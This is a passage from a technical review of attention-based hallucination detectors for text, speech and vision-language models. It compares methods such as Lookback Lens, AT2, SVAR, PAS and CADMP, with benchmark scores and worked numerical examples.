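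The simplest of the three measures calculates roughness by computing aⱼ₋₁ − 2aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁ for each weight aⱼ, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root. If a head gives five neighbouring tokens weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its roughness is 0.2, ignoring the two ends. If the weights are 0.3, 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.3, the roughness is about 1.04. Both sets add up to 0.9, so the lookback ratio cannot distinguish them. The measure that did best overall uses a Fourier transform to break the sequence of weights into waves, and keeps only the fastest ones, in which the weights alternate between high and low at almost every token. As in Lookback Lens, a logistic regression combines the values from all heads.

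Qi and colleagues compared the detectors on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using four sets of responses to source texts. The Fourier version had average AUROCs of 0.805, 0.820 and 0.853, compared with 0.787, 0.803 and 0.848 for Lookback Lens, a gain of 0.5 to 1.8 points. The gain reached 6.6 points on one model's summaries. Summaries were the hardest set for both detectors on every model. The scores for single tokens are partly based on coarse labels, because GPT-4o labeled only whole sentences in HalluRAG, one of the two collections. In the other, RAGTruth, people marked the unsupported spans, according to *CORTEX* (2026).

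It is less clear why jagged attention should indicate an invented claim. Qi and colleagues offer a proof that, in a simplified one-layer model, a lower bound on roughness rises with the number of topics in the text. But the number of topics is a property of the source and does not show whether the source supports a particular claim. Attention can also be rough when a head copies a word correctly, because the head may put almost all its weight on one token. With weights of 0, 0, 0.9, 0 and 0, the roughness is 2.2, higher than in the jagged example. The classifier therefore has to learn, for each head, whether roughness is a sign of a supported or an invented claim.

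Attention to the source contributed more to the Fourier detector than attention to the model's own words. *AggTruth* (2025) uses only attention to the supplied passage.

### Concentrated attention

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head's attention is from an even spread:

divergence = ln T − H

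T is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and H is the entropy of its weights, which is largest when they are all equal. With four tokens, the divergence is 0 for equal weights, about 0.45 for weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 1.39 when all the weight is on one token. A logistic regression again combines the values from the heads to predict whether the answer is correct.

For three models with three to seven billion parameters, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on general-knowledge questions, 0.89 to 0.91 on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that combine several facts, and 0.77 to 0.95 on school maths. The misconception figures come from only 216 examples.

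Other summaries of the attention map do about as well as divergence on general knowledge. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) treats the tokens as a network linked by attention weights and uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network. Van Dijk quotes this method's scores for the smallest of the three models as 0.836 on general knowledge and 0.829 on misconceptions, compared with 0.835 and 0.906 for divergence.

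Most of these questions came without a source text, so the results show that attention can help predict errors but not that it can identify whether a claim came from a document. Part of the signal also exists before the model starts writing. In a further test on general knowledge, attention within the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 for attention during the answer. The detector may therefore be partly measuring how hard or unclear the question is.

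Van Dijk found that extremely concentrated attention was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Names made up 73% of the words with the most concentrated attention, so a monitor that treats concentrated attention as a sign that an answer is right could miss errors in names, the words that people most need to check.

### Transcribing and translating speech

Attention has a more definite pattern to follow in speech transcription, because a transcript keeps the words in the order they were spoken. In some heads, attention moves steadily forward through the recording as the model writes. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) shows a head where this movement breaks down when the model invents a transcript, and attention falls back to the start of the recording. Most of the attention stays on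 the audio, so the audio's share does not necessarily drop.

Their detector therefore uses four measures for each attention head: the share of attention that goes to the audio rather than the model's own words, the similarity of attention to the audio from one step to the next, the entropy of attention over the audio, and the entropy of attention over the text. The similarity rises when attention stays in one place.

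The researchers tested the detector on two open models, Voxtral-3B and Qwen-2-Audio. To label the training data, they hand-checked 1,950 transcripts, found 142 hallucinations, and used these to set a cut-off for an automatic score that compares each transcript with the correct one. About 98% of the transcripts above the cut-off were hallucinations, but the cut-off caught only 44% of all hallucinations, so the detector learned mainly from severe cases.

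Only about 3% of transcripts in the main test were hallucinations, so the researchers report PR-AUC, which averages the share of flags that are correct over every threshold. A random detector would score about 0.03, the same as the hallucination rate. The comparison figures in the table come from the best method that uses only the probabilities the model gives to its own words.

| Test | Model | Attention detector | Word probabilities |
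|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary speeches | Voxtral-3B | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Parliamentary speeches | Qwen-2-Audio | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Phone calls | Voxtral-3B | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Phone calls | Qwen-2-Audio | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The detector was trained on parliamentary speeches. In the Voxtral test on such speeches, it caught 62% of the hallucinations, and 65% of its flags were correct. On phone calls, it flagged 76% of Qwen's transcripts, although only about 21% were hallucinations. The ranking was still informative, since its score of 0.61 was far above 0.21, but the threshold for flagging no longer suited the data. Using only about 100 stable features raised Voxtral's score on phone calls to 0.64, presumably because a smaller classifier overfits less.

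Detectors trained on transcription failed almost completely on translation, scoring 0.08 for Voxtral and 0.15 for Qwen, when guessing would score 0.05. After training on translations, they scored 0.44 for both models, compared with 0.17 and 0.25 for word probabilities. Even then, they caught at most 28% of the bad translations at the chosen threshold, and Waldendorf and colleagues conclude that the detectors are less sensitive to subtle errors.

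### Why many heads work better than one

These detectors can work if attention differs consistently between supported and unsupported claims, even if no head explains the model's output. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that alternative attention weights could lead to the same output, but this doesn't undermine the detectors, because they rely on the weights a model normally produces.

A classifier can also combine heads whose lookback ratios change in opposite directions. Suppose head A has a ratio of 0.40 at supported claims and 0.20 at unsupported ones, while head B has 0.20 and 0.40. Their average is 0.30 in both cases, so it can't separate the two, but A minus B is 0.20 for supported claims and −0.20 for unsupported ones. Lookback Lens uses both types of head. When Chuang and colleagues trained it on answers and tested it on marked spans in summaries, the 100 heads with the largest coefficients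 scored 0.828. The top 100 heads of type A alone scored 0.754, and the top 100 of type B scored 0.744. They suggest that type B heads keep the text consistent with what the model has already written, so these heads should be attending to recent words.

Many heads also carry overlapping information. When van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest coefficients, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. A large coefficient therefore doesn't mean that the detector depends on that head, let alone that the model does.

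However, a regularity may hold only for the task the classifier was trained on. In the speech models, only 8% to 32% of the 50 most useful heads for transcription were also among the 50 most useful for translation, depending on the measure and the model. Some of this difference may be chance, because a classifier can rely on either of two heads that carry the same information.

### Predicting the effect of removing a passage

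Training a classifier on hallucination labels teaches it which attention patterns accompany errors. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, train on the result of a causal test instead. Their method, AT2, predicts how much less likely a sentence would become if the model could not read a given part of the source. The score for each part is

score = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ

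where Aₕ is the attention from head h to that part, averaged over the words of the sentence, and θₕ is a learned coefficient for the head.

To learn the coefficients θ, they take 2,000 examples and, 32 times for each, hide a random set of the source tokens, half of them on average. Each time, they measure the probability of the original sentence. They then adjust θ so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens track this probability as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new sentence afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

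In one example, a match report lists field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards by the kicker Neil Rackers. A small model, Phi-3.5-mini, writes that he made three field goals and gives those distances. AT2 gives its highest scores to tokens related to that sentence, while plain average attention ranks a seemingly arbitrary token first.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models with up to eight billion parameters. They removed the five highest-scoring parts of the source to see how far the sentence's probability fell, and checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients, and performed about as well as a method that needs at least 32 extra runs for every new example. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, which was not the case for the speech detectors.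 This may be because a head's role in carrying information from the source is more stable across tasks than the pattern that accompanies errors.

AT2 therefore addresses much of the previous section's objection to treating attention as evidence of what a model used, at least for text and small models. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar approach to regions of an image.

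The method adds up separate effects, so it can't represent parts of the source that substitute for each other, such as two paragraphs that state the same fact. It also saves less computation with fast implementations of attention. These don't store the attention weights, so a monitor has to recompute them from saved hidden states. The timing above includes this step.

### Claims that distort the source

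AT2 can help show whether a model drew on a document to make a claim, but not whether the claim is accurate. Suppose a report says that sales fell by 12% in March, and the model's summary says that they rose by 12% that month. The model needed the report to get the figure and the month. Hiding the report's sentence from the model would therefore make the false summary less likely, and attention to the report could be as high as for a correct summary.

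Such errors are especially hard to catch because a model computes its attention before it chooses the next word. If it gives "rose" a probability of 0.5 and "fell" 0.4, the attention weights behind those probabilities are the same whichever word it writes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. For the same reason, when Chuang and colleagues used Lookback Lens to choose between possible continuations, they had to score groups of words rather than single words. Attention at later words can differ because the model then processes the word it wrote, but a detector cannot catch the error from the attention at the step where it occurs.

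The AUROCs for Lookback Lens don't show how often it misses distortions, because GPT-4o gave distortions and inventions the same label. Lookback Lens could also flag a claim that the document supports, if the model stated the claim from memory and its lookback ratio was therefore low.

Attention can still help check distorted claims by finding the passage to compare them with. In the sales example, AT2 should highlight the sentence about March, and a person or an entailment model could then detect that "rose" contradicts "fell". The person or model judges whether the claim is accurate, and attention only reduces how much text they have to compare.

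## Can attention to a picture flag objects that are not in it?

Unlike the source of a summary, a picture has no words to check a description against, so research on VLMs has concentrated on the easily defined error of naming an object that is not in the picture. Detectors for this error compute a score at the object's name, and most start from the model's attention to the image at that point.

### How researchers label invented objects

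*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, the labelling method that most of these studies use. It uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people outlined 80 kinds of object and wrote captions. CHAIR makes each word in a model's description singular and uses a list of synonyms to match it to one of the 80 kinds, so that "player" counts as "person". CHAIR counts an object as real if the annotators outlined it or mentioned it in a caption, and as invented otherwise. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources, because the annotators outlined dining tables but not the coffee tables that people also call "table", and captions leave out many of the objects in a scene.

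CHAIR ignores everything outside its 80 kinds of object. A bowl is one of them but a kettle is not, so a model could invent a kettle without affecting its score. CHAIR also counts a red bowl as correct when the picture shows a blue one. *Beyond the Global Scores* uses labels from GPT-4o instead, because the CHAIR software often missed words or returned too many in ambiguous cases.

POPE, a benchmark from 2023, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 1,500 COCO photographs and six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. Some of the absent objects are random, some are common across the collection, and some often appear alongside the objects in the picture, as a microwave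 might in a kitchen. POPE inherits COCO's labelling mistakes. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the pictures and found that the errors were unevenly spread across these groups, and that correcting them notably changed the ranking of models.

Both methods record whether a word is accurate, but not whether it is grounded. If a model correctly guesses that there is a bowl, the bowl counts as real, and a detector that flags it is marked as raising a false alarm, even though the picture played no part in the guess. A model can invent a bowl because it misread a cloth or because of a habit of language, and CHAIR labels both mistakes the same way. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" includes an invented fork. A classifier that saw only the picture predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a language model that saw only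 the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

### How much attention the image gets

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, add up the image's share of attention over part of the model. Their summed visual attention ratio (SVAR) is

SVAR = Σₗ (1/H) Σₕ sₗₕ

where sₗₕ is the image share of head h in layer l, H is the number of heads per layer, and the first sum runs over layers 5 to 18.

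Jiang and colleagues chose these layers by studying the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Attention to the image was consistently high from layer 5 to layer 26. The words that the logit lens produced from the image tokens had little to do with the image patches up to layer 18, but matched them from layer 19 onwards. They infer that the object's name gathers visual information in the earlier layers, the only ones SVAR covers, and that the model interprets this information in the later ones.

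Suppose a model describes the kitchen from the first section and adds a bowl that is not there. Across the 14 layers, the image share averages 0.30 at "kettle" and 0.20 at "bowl". SVAR is 14 × 0.30 = 4.2 for the kettle and 14 × 0.20 = 2.8 for the bowl. A monitor that flags objects with an SVAR below 3.5 would flag only the bowl.

Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 2,000 COCO photographs, and collected 4,397 real and 1,842 invented object names from the descriptions. SVAR reached an AUROC of 0.74, which was 8.8% higher than their baseline, internal confidence. This baseline uses the logit lens to find the highest probability that any image token gives to the object's name at any layer. They also report an average precision of 0.88, but that is for identifying real objects rather than invented ones. About 70% of the names were real, so a random ranking would score about 0.70.

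### How much attention the model's own words get

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measure attention to the words that the model has already written. They suspect that a model which stops using the picture continues from its own text instead. After "a kitchen with a stove, a sink and", for example, a bowl is a likely continuation whatever the picture shows. Their Prelim Attention Score (PAS) is

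PAS = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕⱼ

where Aₕⱼ is the weight that head h gives to earlier output token j. The score uses only the model's first layer, and a high value suggests an invention. If "bowl" gives 0.30 of its first-layer attention to earlier words and "kettle" gives 0.15, a threshold of 0.20 would flag the bowl.

The researchers tested PAS on three older models with seven billion parameters, using 5,000 COCO photographs and 5,823 from Pascal VOC, a similar collection with 20 kinds of object. The average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.803 for SVAR, the strongest baseline. Most of this lead came from one model, Shikra, on which PAS scored 0.845 and 0.853 on the two datasets, while SVAR scored 0.719 and 0.729. On LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the average lead was less than 0.01, and SVAR scored higher on MiniGPT-4's descriptions of COCO photographs.

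The use of the first layer casts doubt on the explanation. A token's query at that layer comes from its starting vector, before attention has added any information about the picture or the sentence. Attention to almost any part of the input also works about equally well there. On LLaVA-1.5, the AUROC was 0.842 for earlier words, 0.841 for the image, 0.839 for the instructions and 0.831 for the marker that opens the sequence. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are correlated, because the attention shares must sum to 1. Something that changes all the shares together, such as the word's position in the description, could produce the same result.

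They also tested their explanation more directly. They kept the description up to the object's name, replaced the picture with other pictures, one for each kind of object in the collection, and measured how much the name's score depended on having the original picture. The best version of this causal test had an average AUROC of 0.822. It beat PAS on MiniGPT-4 but lost on the other two models. Even a perfect measure of dependence on the picture would make some mistakes, because when a model misidentifies a folded cloth as a bowl, the word "bowl" still depends on the picture.

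Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, also examine the model's own words but find a difference in the opposite direction. They multiply each attention weight A by its gradient:

saliency = |A × ∂L/∂A|

L is a loss that falls as the model gives the word a higher probability, so the gradient measures how much a change in the weight would affect that probability. The researchers then average over heads and rescale each layer. In about 12,000 words that people had labelled, invented words had much lower saliency towards the preceding word than correct ones. The averages for invented and correct words were 0.193 and 0.472 in LLaVA-1.5, 0.355 and 0.664 in Qwen2-VL, and 0.224 and 0.508 in InternVL, all with seven billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model invents things when the words it has just written have too little influence on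 the next one.

Both findings could be true of the same model, because a word can attend strongly to earlier words that have little effect on it. The explanations are harder to reconcile. If relying on its own text made a model invent objects, attending more to that text should make it invent more of them. But when Zhang and colleagues multiplied LLaVA-1.5's attention to its most recent words by 1.15, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 48.0% to 38.4%. The benefit has a narrow range, since the share was 50.2% when they doubled this attention and also made the model reject words with low saliency.

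Zhang and colleagues report no AUROC, and their figures seem inconsistent. For LLaVA-1.5, invented words scored 0.193 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.087, so practically none should score above 0.9. In a second analysis, however, 18% to 28% of the words that scored between 0.9 and 1.0 were invented, depending on the model. The second analysis may have used a different scale. They attribute one high-saliency mistake by Qwen2-VL to overconfidence. Computing the gradients adds 30% to 40% to the time per word and needs so much memory that they could not run their full method on a model with 72 billion parameters.

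Their formula also takes the absolute value of the product, which discards whether an earlier word made the object's name more or less likely. Gradients were useful in the 2022 tests by Liu and colleagues because they carried that information.

### How scattered the attention is

*Beyond the Global Scores* starts from the observation that attention for a real object tends to form a compact cluster on the object, while attention for an invented one is scattered. Its Attention Dispersion Score (ADS) takes the average attention map of a layer and keeps the 10% of patches with the most attention. It groups neighbouring patches into clusters and drops the smallest clusters, which are often attention sinks. The score is then

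ADS = (1 − m) × E

where m is the total attention on the remaining clusters. E is the entropy of the attention outside the top 10%, on a scale where 0 means that it all falls on one patch and 1 means an even spread over the whole picture.

In the kitchen example, suppose that a sink raises the image share at "bowl" to 0.30, the same as at "kettle". SVAR is now 4.2 for both words, so it fails to flag the bowl. At "kettle", a cluster on the kettle holds 0.20 of the attention and E is 0.90, so ADS is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. At "bowl", most of the top patches are isolated and drop out. The remaining clusters hold only 0.02 and E is 0.97, so ADS is 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.95. The higher score indicates that the bowl is more likely to be invented. A small real object could also get a high ADS, since a knife that covers two patches might lose its cluster.

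The second measure, Cross-modal Grounding Consistency (CGC), uses hidden states instead of attention. It computes the cosine similarity between the word's hidden state and that of each patch, then averages the highest 5% of these values. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the average is low if no patch has a hidden state similar to that of "bowl".

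The researchers trained a classifier on both scores from every layer, using 3,600 COCO photographs, and tested it on 400. Its best AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the strongest baseline, which applies the logit lens to the image tokens. For both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, the classifier's best was 0.94 and the baseline scored 0.89.

Attention accounts for most of this performance. ADS alone scored 0.86, 0.93 and 0.90, and adding CGC raised these scores to 0.92, 0.95 and 0.94. No single range of layers did as well as all the layers together. On LLaVA-1.5, ADS scored 0.86 with all layers, 0.72 with layers 6 to 12, and less with later ranges.

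### Changes between layers and covered patches

Attention also moves around the picture from one layer to the next. Wen and colleagues measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

drift = Σₓ pᵢ(x) ln(pᵢ(x) / pᵢ₋₁(x))

Here pᵢ(x) is the fraction of layer i's image attention that falls on patch x. If a layer divides its attention equally between two patches and the next layer divides it 0.9 to 0.1, the drift is 0.37. If the division stays the same, the drift is 0. The total amount of attention on the image doesn't affect the drift. In Qwen2.5-VL, invented objects showed more drift on average than real ones, mainly between layers 8 and 16.

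Their detector, CADMP, adds a causal test. It finds the largest drift, takes the attention map from the layer just before it, and greys out the 30% of the picture that received the most attention. The model then runs again, and the detector records how far the probability of the object's name falls. A classifier receives the drift at every layer and the probabilities from both runs.

Wen and colleagues tested CADMP on descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs, splitting the data so that no photograph had objects in both the training and test sets. The table gives AUROCs for the full detector and its parts. The strongest baseline was a classifier trained on the raw attention maps for LLaVA-1.5, and SVAR for the other two models.

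| Model | Drift only | Probabilities only | Both | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.857 | 0.728 | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 0.803 | 0.661 | 0.826 | 0.742 |
| InternVL2.5, 4 billion | 0.863 | 0.578 | 0.871 | 0.825 |

Covering part of the picture and running the model again adds only 0.8 to 2.3 points to the result from attention alone. This small gain does not show that causal tests measure groundedness worse than attention does, because the labels measure accuracy. The covered patches may also be the wrong ones, as the heatmap tests in the second section suggest. And a kitchen is still recognisable with 30% of the picture covered, so a bowl remains plausible.

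The useful information is spread over many layers. Replacing the full sequence of drifts with its largest value lowered the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 from 0.880 to 0.727. A sudden jump in attention is therefore a weak sign by itself that an object is invented, and the classifier has to learn which layers normally change and by how much.

Detectors that differ in this way can still have similar accuracy. On Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions, every detector in the comparison had an accuracy between 86.6% and 87.6%, although their AUROCs ranged from 0.636 to 0.826. Presumably about 87% of the objects were real, so a detector that flagged nothing would be about as accurate.

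On the yes/no questions of POPE, attention contributed little. CADMP scored 0.814, 0.825 and 0.811 on the three models. The entropy of the model's word probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, scored 0.811, 0.808 and 0.832. *Beyond the Global Scores* also reports weaker results on POPE. Its detector fell to 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5, and SVAR scored 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Only 217 of the 3,556 answers in that test were wrong.

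### Training a model on the whole attention sequence

The detectors described so far reduce each attention map to a few numbers. *VADE* (Prabhakaran, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained model for that step. It collects the attention score that each head in each layer gives to every image patch and every earlier word, which makes 1,024 numbers per token in LLaVA-1.5. A small one-layer transformer then processes the whole sequence of scores and predicts whether the current phrase is a hallucination.

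VADE uses the attention scores from before the softmax, which worked better than the attention weights in the researchers' tests. The softmax loses information because it keeps only the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 5, 4 and 3, even though the second set indicates a better fit between the query and every key.

The training data came from M-HalDetect, in which people marked the inaccurate phrases in detailed descriptions of COCO photographs. Prabhakaran and colleagues trained on 12,800 descriptions and tested on 3,200. They report PR-AUC, and guessing would score 0.237 on this data. The table shows four ways of using a model's internal values.

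| Detector | Idefics, 9 billion parameters | Qwen-VL, 9 billion | LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | Idefics2, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention to image and text, no training | 0.301 | 0.376 | 0.354 | 0.349 |
| Best probe on hidden states | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Classifier on each head's average attention | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.775 | 0.797 |
| VADE | 0.749 | 0.737 | 0.815 | 0.847 |

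A classifier that reads the whole sequence scores 3 to 5 points higher than one that receives each head's average. Moving from an untrained average to any trained classifier gives a much larger gain. The untrained score must treat all heads alike and also flags words that need no support from the picture. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that about 30% to 40% of the tokens with low image attention were prepositions, punctuation, word endings and the like.

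For LLaVA-1.5, average image attention scored slightly better with only the 10 heads whose attention varied most than with all heads (0.352 against 0.331). But VADE did much worse with only those 10 heads (0.632 against 0.815), so heads that seem uninformative on their own still help a trained detector.

### Where the gains come from

Each of these studies reports that its own detector scores highest, but the older detectors' scores vary widely between studies. The table gives the AUROCs of SVAR and each study's new detector on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of COCO photographs.

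| Comparison | SVAR | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.74 | – |
| Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | 0.815 | 0.842 (PAS) |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.809 | 0.874 (CADMP) |
| *Beyond the Global Scores*, main results | 0.75 | 0.88 (ADS and CGC) |
| *Beyond the Global Scores*, supplement | 0.851 | 0.894 (SVAR, ADS and CGC) |

SVAR's scores range from 0.74 to 0.85, a spread wider than most of the claimed improvements. The studies used different photographs, instructions and labels, and some trained a classifier on SVAR's features while others used the plain sum. The last two rows come from the same paper. In its main results, the new detector leads SVAR by 13 points on LLaVA-1.5 and by 26 on Qwen2.5-VL. In the supplement, adding the new features to a classifier that uses SVAR's features improves its score by 4 and 2 points.

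Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they suggest that training on labelled examples helps most, particularly when the classifier can treat layers and heads separately. Hidden states add less once a detector uses attention well. In the same supplement, adding CGC to SVAR and ADS raised the AUROC by 0.4 to 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues compare saliency with attention only through example maps, so their results do not show whether gradients improve detection.

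Besides needing labels, the supervised methods in these studies need a new classifier for each model, because the relevant layers and heads differ. An untrained score avoids this but may work less well on a new model. In Wen and colleagues' tests, SVAR scored 0.809 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.825 on InternVL2.5 and 0.742 on Qwen2.5-VL. Its layer range came from LLaVA-1.5, so part of the drop on Qwen may be because Qwen's layers function differently. All the main tests used models with four to nine billion parameters, and the newest, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, are well behind current models.

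### Other pictures and other errors

Detectors lose some accuracy when the questions or the photographs change. When Wen and colleagues trained CADMP on POPE and tested it on questions about Pascal VOC photographs, it scored between 0.826 and 0.876, 5 to 10 points below a version trained on Pascal VOC. When they trained it on Pascal VOC and tested it on POPE, it scored about 0.75, a loss of 6 to 8 points. The classifier trained on raw attention maps did worse in every one of these tests.

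Prabhakaran and colleagues tested VADE on ViGoR, another set of descriptions with human labels. VADE scored between 0.668 and 0.725, while the best hidden-state probes fell to between 0.442 and 0.542. Guessing would score 0.252. As with Lookback Lens in the previous section, attention carried over to new data better than hidden states did. But ViGoR's pictures come from COCO's 2017 training set, which contains most of the 2014 validation photographs that M-HalDetect drew from, so some pictures may appear in both datasets.

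All of these tests used everyday photographs. Los Alamos Daily Post's *Seeing Or Guessing?*, a news release from the laboratory where several of the PAS researchers work, suggests that the score could eventually support checks on medical images, scientific documents and engineering diagrams. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested it only on detailed descriptions of COCO and Pascal VOC photographs, and they leave other tasks and kinds of error to future work. Chest X-rays have little in common with photographs of separate, familiar objects, and attention heatmaps did poorly on them in the second section.

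Only Wen and colleagues report separate results for errors other than invented objects. They tested Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER, a set of 1,004 pictures with yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations.

| Type of question | CADMP | Entropy of word probabilities | CADMP trained only on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.732 |
| Attributes | 0.808 | 0.790 | 0.767 |
| Relations | 0.731 | 0.554 | 0.664 |

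For objects and attributes, CADMP barely improves on the model's own uncertainty. It helps most with relations, such as whether one object is behind another, where uncertainty is almost useless.

AMBER's attribute questions mix colour, number, size and state, so the result does not show how well the detector handles counts. M-HalDetect's annotators marked any inaccurate phrase, which should include wrong colours and positions, but Prabhakaran and colleagues do not report these separately. A wrong attribute is probably harder to catch than an invented object, because a model that calls a blue bowl red can still attend to the right patches. The same applies to a misread label or price tag, but none of these studies tests a detector on text in images.

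## Why do some studies find no link between attention and correctness?

The image detectors in the previous section predict invented objects well above chance, and some of them use little more than the share of attention the model gives to the image. Other studies of the same models, often using the same collection of photographs, found that attention looks the same whether the model is right or wrong. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things, and some arises because the simplest detectors respond to a word's position in the description as well as, or instead of, the model's use of the image.

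### Equal attention to real and invented objects

Wang and colleagues, whose masking test appeared in the first section, had the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO photographs. They used CHAIR to separate the names of real objects from the names of invented ones, and tracked each name's attention across the model's layers. Words that don't name objects attend little to the picture after the first two layers.

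In layers 20 to 27, the names of real and invented objects attended to the image about equally on average. If models invented objects because they attended too little to the image, the difference should be clear in these layers, where object names attend to it most. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters), Shikra (7 billion) and Qwen2-VL (7 billion), choosing the layers in each model where the image dominates. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the three models.

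### What the attended patches contain

Since the amount of attention didn't separate the two groups, Wang and colleagues examined what the model was attending to. Their detector picks out nouns with an average image share above 0.15 in layers 20 to 27. For each noun, it takes the three image tokens that received the most attention and uses the logit lens to decode each token into a word. If none of the three words matches the object's name or a close synonym, the detector flags the object as invented.

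When LLaVA-1.5 named a suitcase that was in the picture, for example, the attended patches decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it named a handbag that was not there, they decoded to "bottle", and when it named a bicycle that was not there, they decoded to "truck" or "motor".

The table compares this check with three earlier detectors on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 500 photographs. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, recall is the share of inventions the detector caught, and F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

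| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens check of attended patches | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.793 |
| SVAR (summed image attention, layers 5 to 18) | 0.650 | 0.722 | 0.684 |
| Internal confidence (logit lens on all patches) | 0.672 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| Uncertainty of the word | 0.597 | 0.642 | 0.618 |

Part of the lead comes from using three patches, which gave the best result. F1 was 0.696 with one patch and 0.733 with five, both still above SVAR. The check did less well on the other models, with F1 scores of 0.763 for the larger LLaVA-1.5, 0.719 for Shikra and 0.700 for Qwen2-VL. In Qwen2-VL, the logit lens produces meaningful words only in the last one or two layers, so the check has few usable layers.

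SVAR's score suggests that the amount of attention carries some information. In a similar sample of 500 photographs, about 20% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 named were invented. If the proportion was similar here, random flags would be right about 20% of the time, whereas SVAR's were right 65% of the time. SVAR uses layers 5 to 18, while Wang and colleagues compared the averages in layers 20 to 27, so the amount of attention might be informative in the earlier layers but not in the later ones.

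### Two kinds of invented object

Wang and colleagues masked the most attended image patches and had the model describe the image again. About twice as many invented objects disappeared from the new description as stayed in it.

They attribute the first kind to visual uncertainty, where the model misread an ambiguous area. The invented handbag, for example, came from folds in clothing and small patches of shadow. They attribute the second kind to contextual priors, where the model predicted the object because of the scene. In these cases, the attended patches often decoded to what they really showed. When the model invented a microwave in a kitchen, it was attending to an area that decoded to "vent". When it invented a chair in a bedroom, the attended area decoded to "lamp".

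The ratio is only a rough estimate. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with covering random patches, and the model rewrites the whole description each time, so an object can disappear because the new text is shorter. In their bicycle example, the second description also leaves out a parked car. Covering the patches reduced the share of named objects that were invented from 20.4% to 13.9%, a drop of about a third, which is less than the ratio suggests. This may be partly because their detector misses a fifth of the invented objects and because a new description can contain new ones.

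Another study suggests that expectation is the more common cause. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) groups the words in descriptions by how much the image affects them, and finds most of the invented objects in the group that the image affects least. But most of the real objects are also in that group, so this result does not show that a weak effect from the image makes an object name wrong.

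### The shape of attention and the right answer

Mann and colleagues studied whole answers instead of object names. They tested LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), PaliGemma (3 billion) and Qwen2-VL (7 billion) on 3,090 questions: 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 about counting and spatial relations.

For each layer, they averaged the attention over all heads and all words of the answer, then rescaled it so that the weights on the picture summed to 1. This discards the total amount of attention on the picture and keeps only how it was spread across the patches. They summarized that spread by its entropy and by the number of separate clusters among the most attended patches.

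Neither the number of clusters nor the entropy predicted whether the answer was correct. Their correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012. Both 95% confidence intervals stay within 0.05 of zero, so any linear relationship in the pooled data must be very weak.

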